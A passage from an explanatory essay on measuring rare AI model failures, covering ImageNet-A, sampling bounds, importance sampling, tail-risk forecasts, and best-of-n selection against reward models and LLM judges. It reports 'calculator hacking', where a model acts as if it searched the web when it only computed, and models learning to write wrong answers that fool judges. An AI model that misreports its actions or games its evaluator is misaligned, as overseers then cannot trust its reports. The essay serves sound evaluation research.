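Reweighting the pictures by the 40 new ratings reduced the drop to 5.7 points. Forty ratings are still somewhat noisy, so the team used two statistical methods to remove the remaining bias. One gave 4.6 points, which they consider slightly too high, and the other gave 3.6. The second method assumes a particular family of curves for the true selection frequencies, so the exact figure is less certain than the conclusion that most of the drop came from the choice of pictures.

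The same thing happens when the noisy measurement is a model's answer. BERT may usually get a question right even if it got it wrong once, which is why a retrained copy could answer about a fifth of the *AdversarialQA* questions that the first copy had got wrong. The selected set therefore looks harder for its filter model than it is. This doesn't bias the yield of a complete pool, because the pool also contains hard items that the model got right by luck. But estimating the difficulty of the selected items requires a new measurement, separate from the one used to select them.

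### Random samples and the rule of three

The simplest sound estimate is the fraction of a random sample on which the model fails, with a confidence interval. If a model fails on 20 of 1,000 random inputs, its failure rate is about 2%, and probably between 1.2% and 3.1%.

If the sample contains no failures, the rate may still not be zero. When the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

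(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the *rule of three*, a model that passes 300 random trials could still fail on 1% of inputs. Likewise, if the ImageNet-A filter found no failures among the 50 pictures in a category of ImageNet's own test set, the true failure rate for that category could still be as high as 6%.

Measuring very low failure rates requires very large samples. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) examined models that make almost no mistakes on simple maths problems generated from templates. On one template, the estimated failure rates per million were 254 for a small open model from OpenAI, 328 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 614 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With plain random sampling, reliably distinguishing the first two would take more than 800,000 problems per model. For models with no failures in a million problems, the study gives an upper limit of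 5.3 per million. The rule of three would give 3 per million, but the study's limit matches a stricter calculation that uses 0.5% instead of the rule's 5%.

Templates make it easy to draw a random problem. For a chatbot, the natural pool is its users' requests, which the company that runs it can sample. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI picked random points in past ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next reply, and used a model grader to count the bad replies. They compared the results with those from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are in effect a kept set of real user requests that had made earlier models misbehave.

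OpenAI used both methods to predict whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common after a model's release. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions from the random sample had the right direction 92% of the time, and those from the Challenging Prompts 54%, which is close to chance. This comparison covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material, because the prompts exist only for those categories. Another limitation is that OpenAI was testing its own method. Still, the result is what one would expect if failures collected from an earlier model are a poor guide to how often a newer model fails.

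The rates predicted from the random sample were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but the forecast for "calculator hacking" was far too low. This is when a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same, although they did better where rates had changed a lot.

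People outside a company usually can't sample its traffic, so the team tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI conversations, so an old public sample can still give a rough idea of the rates.

When failures are very rare, the grader's mistakes can outnumber them. If one reply in 100,000 is bad and the grader wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000, it will flag about 11 replies per 100,000, of which only one is bad. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be about 11 times too high. Someone has to check the flagged replies by hand, as people do with a kept set.

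Even a perfect grader can find only the failures in the sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing it. If the sample doesn't contain it, the upper bound from the rule of three is 30 times the true rate.

### Reweighting a skewed sample

One way to find more failures with the same effort is to oversample the inputs on which they are likely and then correct for having done so. Suppose a pool has 10,000 photographs, of which 500 show a small object. Someone tests 200 photographs with small objects and 200 of the others, and the model fails on 80 and 4 of them. The raw failure rate is 84 out of 400, or 21%. But small objects make up only 5% of the pool, so the failure rate for the whole pool is

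0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%

The general method is called *importance sampling*. Each tested input x gets a weight, p(x) / q(x), where p is its probability in the pool and q is its probability in the skewed sample. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failures, divided by the number of inputs tested. Here a failure on a small object has a weight of 0.1, and any other failure has a weight of 1.9. The four failures on the other photographs therefore account for almost half of the estimate, and one more such failure would raise it by nearly half a percentage point.

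Correcting the selection in this way works only if the tester knows each input's probability of selection and every input that could fail has some chance of being selected. ImageNet-A meets neither condition. The cap on confusions would be fairly easy to correct for if the team had drawn the 15 photographs at random, since each would then represent a known number of others. But nobody can state the probability that a student picked a particular dragonfly photograph, and photographs that ResNet-50 got only narrowly wrong had no chance of selection.

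Whether a language model fails also depends on chance, because it can answer the same request differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests, such as how to write a deceptive email to obtain people's bank details. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. A test that tries each input once can therefore miss most of the inputs that sometimes lead to a failure.

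Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. They matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually don't have for commercial systems.

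Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's replies. They break a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. First they send random prompts and pick out the worst tenth of the replies, judged by a measure such as length. They then vary the prompts behind those replies, keep only the variations that do at least as badly, and pick out the worst tenth again. After three rounds, they have found replies that occur roughly one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), without sending thousands of prompts.

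This procedure keeps track of how unlikely each step was. Eshra and colleagues argue that automated searches for harmful prompts find extreme failures but don't show how probable those failures are. Their own probabilities have limited meaning because their prompts are strings of word fragments generated from random numbers. They call the results "controlled reference measures" and say these don't estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

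### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, even if it is tiny. They then extrapolate from how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries.

Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Their method assumes that for large n

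−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants fitted to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. The table shows a made-up case in which the left side of the equation halves whenever n grows tenfold.

| Most dangerous query in | −log₁₀ Q | Probability of the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 100 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 | forecast |
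| 100,000 | 0.5 | about 1 in 3 | forecast |

A developer who tried 1,000 queries once each would probably see one failure or none. But according to the forecast, 100,000 queries would include one that produces the behaviour about a third of the times it is tried.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings for these requests, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than that. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high.

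The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones. In the experiments, a language model wrote both. Real attackers change their requests when they learn what works, and the team did not test that. They also did not test forecasts across more than about three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require running billions of queries.

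Later studies have tried to improve the forecasts or replace them. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probabilities for individual queries, then used a similar extrapolation to predict the risk of unseen queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains AI agents so that their results on a few tasks better predict their worst result on many. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of individual rare events directly, by sampling among a model's internal states.

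Researchers care about very small failure rates because models receive so many queries. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failure nobody saw during development can become prominent once enough people use the model. At a million queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means about one failure a day. However, Jones and colleagues warn that a search optimised to find a behaviour can turn up cases too rare ever to occur in practice. Without an estimate of the rate, we can't tell which failures in a kept set are that rare.

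### Rare random errors and close adversarial ones

For perturbed images, the relation between how common errors are and how a search finds them is different. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) asked whether it is surprising that an attacker can find an error so close to a correctly classified picture, and compared the distance to that error with how often the classifier fails when random noise is added to every pixel value.

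Imagine each picture as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these values. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near the picture. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and causes errors at a rate of μ, then the distance to the nearest error is

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and μ = 1%, this gives 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23.

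The noise has a typical length of σ√n, where n is the number of dimensions, or about 39 for 150,528 dimensions. The nearest error is therefore about 170 times closer to the picture than a typical noisy copy. A change of 0.23 spread evenly over the picture would move each pixel value by about 0.0006, much less than one step on the usual 0–255 scale.

The noise has to be much longer than an attacker's change because nearly all of it goes in directions that don't matter, while an attacker puts the whole change into the direction that points straight at the boundary. Only the part of the noise in that direction can cause an error. That part has a standard deviation of 0.1 however many dimensions there are, and it exceeds 0.23 in 1% of cases.

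Making random errors rarer doesn't move the nearest error very far away. If the error rate fell from 1% to one in a million, the distance would only roughly double, from 0.23 to 0.48. An adversarial error can therefore be close even when random errors are very rare, so finding one is weak evidence of how often noise would cause a failure.

This calculation depends on a flat boundary, which real networks don't have. Ford and colleagues tested several networks and found that, for most pictures, the distance to the nearest error they could find was close to the prediction. One exception was a picture of a panda, which was labelled "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of cases when noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 was added. If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack not limited to a particular wrong label found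 an "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the boundary there were flat, more than a third of the noisy copies would be labelled "indri", so either noise often produces that label or the boundary bends sharply towards the picture.

The boundary can also bend the other way, so that errors are common under random noise even though small perturbations rarely cause them. Other researchers had successfully trained a network for handwritten digits to resist small perturbations, but its accuracy under noise was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

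Part of the argument holds for a boundary of any shape. If a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture are errors, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. No boundary with the same error rate keeps the typical noisy copy farther from an error than a flat one does. But this theorem doesn't guarantee an error near the clean original.

None of this applies directly to unaltered photographs. Two pictures of dragonflies differ in viewpoint, light and background, and no theorem like this one connects the failure rate on such pictures to the distance between them. Ford and colleagues also found that robustness to noise doesn't extend to every natural difference. In one test with heavily reduced contrast, a network trained against perturbations scored 55%, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. Similar training didn't improve ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A.

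The failure rate also affects the two kinds of search differently. A filter has to go through about 1/p random pictures to find one failure, where p is the failure rate. That is about nine pictures at a rate of 11% and a million at a rate of one in a million, and each picture needs a trusted label. In the flat case, the same drop in the rate of random errors would make the change an attacker needs only about four times as large.

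## What changes when items are selected by the evaluator's own score

A filter like the one behind ImageNet-A needs a trusted label for every picture. Systems in everyday use usually have no labels, only an evaluator's score. In *best-of-n selection*, a system generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. For example, a company might have its chatbot write 100 answers to a question and show the user the one that a reward model scores highest. Like the ImageNet-A filter, this can turn up the evaluator's mistakes, but only some of them.

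An app could search a photo collection for the best picture of a jack-o'-lantern by ranking its pictures on ResNet-50's probability for that category. The candle that ResNet-50 confidently labels a jack-o'-lantern would be near the top. A real jack-o'-lantern that the network labels a candle would be near the bottom, where nobody looks. People who build a test set know what both pictures show, so they can keep both errors.

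When items are selected by score, the user therefore sees bad items that the evaluator rates highly, but never good items that it rates low. Underrating a good item still harms the user, who gets something worse than the best candidate available without knowing it.

### ImageNet-O

Hendrycks and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNet-O, that comes closer to selection by score. Its pictures show things outside ImageNet's 1,000 standard categories, such as verdigris, the green coating on old copper. A classifier should have low confidence on these pictures because none of its labels fit. The team started with a larger collection, ImageNet-22K, removed everything in the 1,000 categories, and kept the pictures that ResNet-50 still labeled with high confidence. They then chose 2,000 clear ones by hand.

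The test mixes these outsiders with ordinary pictures from 200 of the known categories and ranks them all by the network's confidence, lowest first. The outsiders should come first. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of outsiders among the pictures ranked so far, averaged over the points where another outsider appears. A perfect ranking scores 100%, while a random one scores about 16.67% because one picture in six is an outsider.

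A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, DenseNet-121 16.1% and DeiT-base 24.8%, so these failures transfer too. But ResNet-50 would have scored about 9% if it had been more confident about every outsider than about every ordinary picture. Its confidence therefore wasn't consistently higher for outsiders, although it was useless for finding them.

The selection was one-sided because the team discarded every picture that got a low score, but the team still knew that every picture in the pool was outside the known categories. An unsorted collection has no such guarantee, so an app that took the most confident predictions from one might return mostly ordinary pictures with the right label. That would depend on how common pictures from outside the known categories are and how their scores compare with the rest.

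### How often the winner is bad

Suppose that 0.1% of candidates are bad and that each of them outscores every good one. The winner is then bad whenever the n candidates include at least one bad one, which has a probability of

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The table compares this with two other cases in which bad candidates are equally common.

| Candidates drawn | Bad ones outscore all good ones | Bad ones score like the rest | Bad ones score below all good ones |
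|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | practically never |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | practically never |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | practically never |

The probability of selecting a bad candidate depends on how many bad candidates have top scores. If bad candidates score like the rest, drawing more candidates doesn't change that probability. If only a tenth of the bad ones outscore the good ones and the others score low, the probability at n = 1,000 falls from 63% to 9.5%.

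Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general formula. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of candidates whose score is higher than a share u of all scores. The winner's average quality is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

As n grows, the factor n · uⁿ⁻¹ puts more weight on the highest scores. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time. The winner's quality can decline with n only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that some higher-scoring candidates are worse on average than lower-scoring ones. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) similarly notes that a reward model can be accurate on typical outputs but wrong about the ones that best-of-n selects.

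The same weighting limits what a small test can find. Gui and colleagues prove that if quality is scored from 0 to 1, a flaw confined to the top share δ of the evaluator's scores can change the average quality of the winner among n items by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. For a flaw in the top 0.1%, that limit is about 0.03 at n = 32 and 0.63 at n = 1,000.

The selected answer can be bad even when the evaluator ranks the candidates correctly. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) analyses hard requests, for which good answers are rare. If only 1% of answers are good, a set of 32 candidates will contain no good answer about 72% of the time, so even a perfect ranking will return a bad one. Sampling more candidates helps in that case.

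### Why the size of the errors matters

Suppose a good answer is worth 1 and a bad one 0, half of all candidates are good, and the score is the answer's worth plus a random error. A candidate with a score of 10 is either good with an error of 9 or bad with an error of 10. The chance that it is good depends on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9. The table gives that chance for three common error distributions, the first with a standard deviation of 1 and the second with a scale of 1.

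| Errors follow | Score of 3 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 92% | 99.99% | almost 100% |
| Laplace distribution | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 60% | 51% |

If errors are normally distributed, large ones are so rare that a very high score almost certainly belongs to a good answer. Student's t has a much heavier tail, so an error of 100 is only slightly rarer than one of 99, and a score of 100 is hardly any evidence of quality. Gui and colleagues prove the general result for quality within fixed limits and errors that don't depend on it. With normal errors, choosing from more candidates keeps improving the winner. With Laplace errors, the benefit levels off, and with heavy-tailed errors, the winner eventually becomes no better than a random candidate.

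Errors may also be larger for bad answers than for good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If both groups have normally distributed scores, the group with the larger spread wins in the long run, even if its average is lower. When correct answers have the higher average and incorrect ones the larger spread, accuracy first rises with n and later falls. The best incorrect answer catches up at roughly

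n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and incorrect answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations.

The value of n* is extremely sensitive to the gap between the averages. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, n* is about 260 when the gap is 1 and about 4.5 billion when the gap is 2. A decline that is certain in theory may therefore never happen at any practical n.

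### The 2022 experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of such a decline. Having people judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the team used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. Finally, they selected answers by a proxy's score and checked those answers with the gold model.

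The gold score first rose with n and then fell. The curve that fitted best was

R = d(α − βd), with d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here R is the gain in the gold score over a single random answer. The quantity d measures how far selection shifts the answers away from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. R peaks at d = α/2β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

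| n | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example the curve peaks at about n = 150 and then declines slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its prediction up to n = 60,000, which makes the result more convincing than if they had fitted the curve afterwards. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also led to higher gold scores.

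Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the gold score and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed, choosing a higher proxy score always raises the expected gold score, though by less than the proxy score rises. The main proposed explanation is that strong selection picks answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the proxy scores longer answers higher even where extra length no longer helps.

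The main limitation is that the gold standard is a model rather than a person, so any mistake it shares with its proxies counts as a success. The models are also several generations old.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 answers per request. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded each one's peak gold score across values of n. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that continues, a second gain as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would require about 1.2 billion in total. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost as well and implies only 150 million. The peaks measure how much a proxy can help at the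 best n, but not how much a larger n would hurt.

### Newer tests of reward models

Gui and colleagues looked for declines in a public collection from 2024. The collection has 32 answers per question, with correctness labels that don't depend on a reward model. It covers 13 reward models on five tasks, or 65 combinations. In 59 of them, the answers in the top eighth of scores were on average at least as good as a random answer. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a test of short Python programs.

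With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. With three other models, accuracy fell from the start. Picking the best of 32 programs by InternLM2-7B's score was 17.1 points less accurate than picking one at random. The loss was 16.5 points with Starling-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B, so even a large reward model could lower accuracy.

In a separate experiment, four reward models scored 256 answers to each of many maths problems. None showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy as n increased when it received both the question and the answer. One model showed a clear decline when it received only the answer, with accuracy six points lower at n = 256 than at its peak at n = 4. That decline was no longer clear when a placeholder replaced the missing question, so the unusual format may have caused it.

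Gui and colleagues argue that standard measures can hide flaws among the highest scores. In their own data, however, one standard measure, how often a reward model ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, was about as good as their new measure at predicting where limiting n would help. Reward models that are weak overall also tend to have unreliable top scores.

Yano and colleagues had 10,000 answers for each problem, enough to study much larger values of n. They scored the answers to maths and programming problems with six reward models that rank highly on a standard test. Accuracy usually improved more slowly than it would have with perfect selection, and in some settings it levelled off or fell. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. They take this pattern as possible evidence that accuracy often declines in practice. By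 their own formula, though, greater variation in the scores of incorrect answers doesn't show that the decline happens at a realistic n.

### Language models as judges

Many developers now ask a general language model to judge the candidates. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judge its own work. Selecting one of the 16 by the judge's verdict, instead of taking a single program, raised the judge's acceptance rate from about 47% to 88%, but the share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Selection did no harm here, although almost all of the improvement measured by the judge was false.

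Using a larger judge, Qwen3-8B, reduced the gap between apparent and real success from 59 points to 38. Making it write its own solution first, with the candidate still in view, reduced the gap to 23. The same instruction made the small judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that selection by a judge kept helping as the number of candidate answers grew. With judges of 20 and 30 billion parameters, the chosen answers scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer when there were 4 candidates and 17.2 points higher when there were 40. But the final grader was also a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, and one of the judges, GPT-OSS-20B, was a smaller model from the same family. Some of the gain could come from errors that the judge and grader share, which can't happen when program tests do the grading.

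Judges can also fail at selection without giving bad answers especially high scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested one judge on 5,000 requests with four answers each. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same request. Using the judge to select answers achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. The judge gave both answers the same score in 67% of the pairs, so it often couldn't choose between them. In a related test with two answers per request, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%.

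*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges were less accurate at picking a verified reference from several candidates than at comparing it with one alternative. Some drop is inevitable because the reference has to beat every alternative. A judge that prefers the reference to any one alternative 80% of the time would rank it above all of five independent alternatives only 33% of the time. So the result alone doesn't show that bad candidates get unusually high scores.

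### What collected failures can predict

ImageNet-A suggests that a second evaluator may repeat the first one's mistakes, and Zhou found the same with language models. Three judges, two of them from the same family, unanimously accepted about 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times as many as they would if their errors were independent. When Zhou trained a model to satisfy its own judgement, judges from other families also accepted the wrong answers it learned to write. Requiring several judges to agree will therefore remove fewer bad selections than their separate error rates suggest.

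ImageNet-A can't predict whether best-of-n selection will go wrong, because that depends on how common bad candidates are and how their scores compare with good ones'. The filter removed the information about how common failures are. It also required only a low probability for the correct category, not a high one for any wrong category. An error like the candle could score high enough to be selected, while a photograph with 20% for its top label probably would not. ImageNet-A counts each as one failure.

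Suppose two evaluators misjudge the same 0.1% of candidates, but one gives them middling scores and the other gives them the highest scores. Both would have zero accuracy on a test set containing only those failures. In best-of-1,000 selection, the first would almost never pick a bad candidate, while the second would pick one 63% of the time. ImageNet-O would distinguish them better because its images had to receive high scores to be included, but it doesn't contain good and bad candidates in their natural proportions.

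One can test the selection directly by running it on a sample of real requests and having people or program tests check the winners. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to choose a limit on the number of candidates and the other half to check it. In the six combinations with unreliable top scores, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 points compared with always using 32 candidates. They warn against extrapolating beyond the number of candidates tested. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also proposes tuning the strength of selection instead of always taking the highest score from the largest feasible pool.
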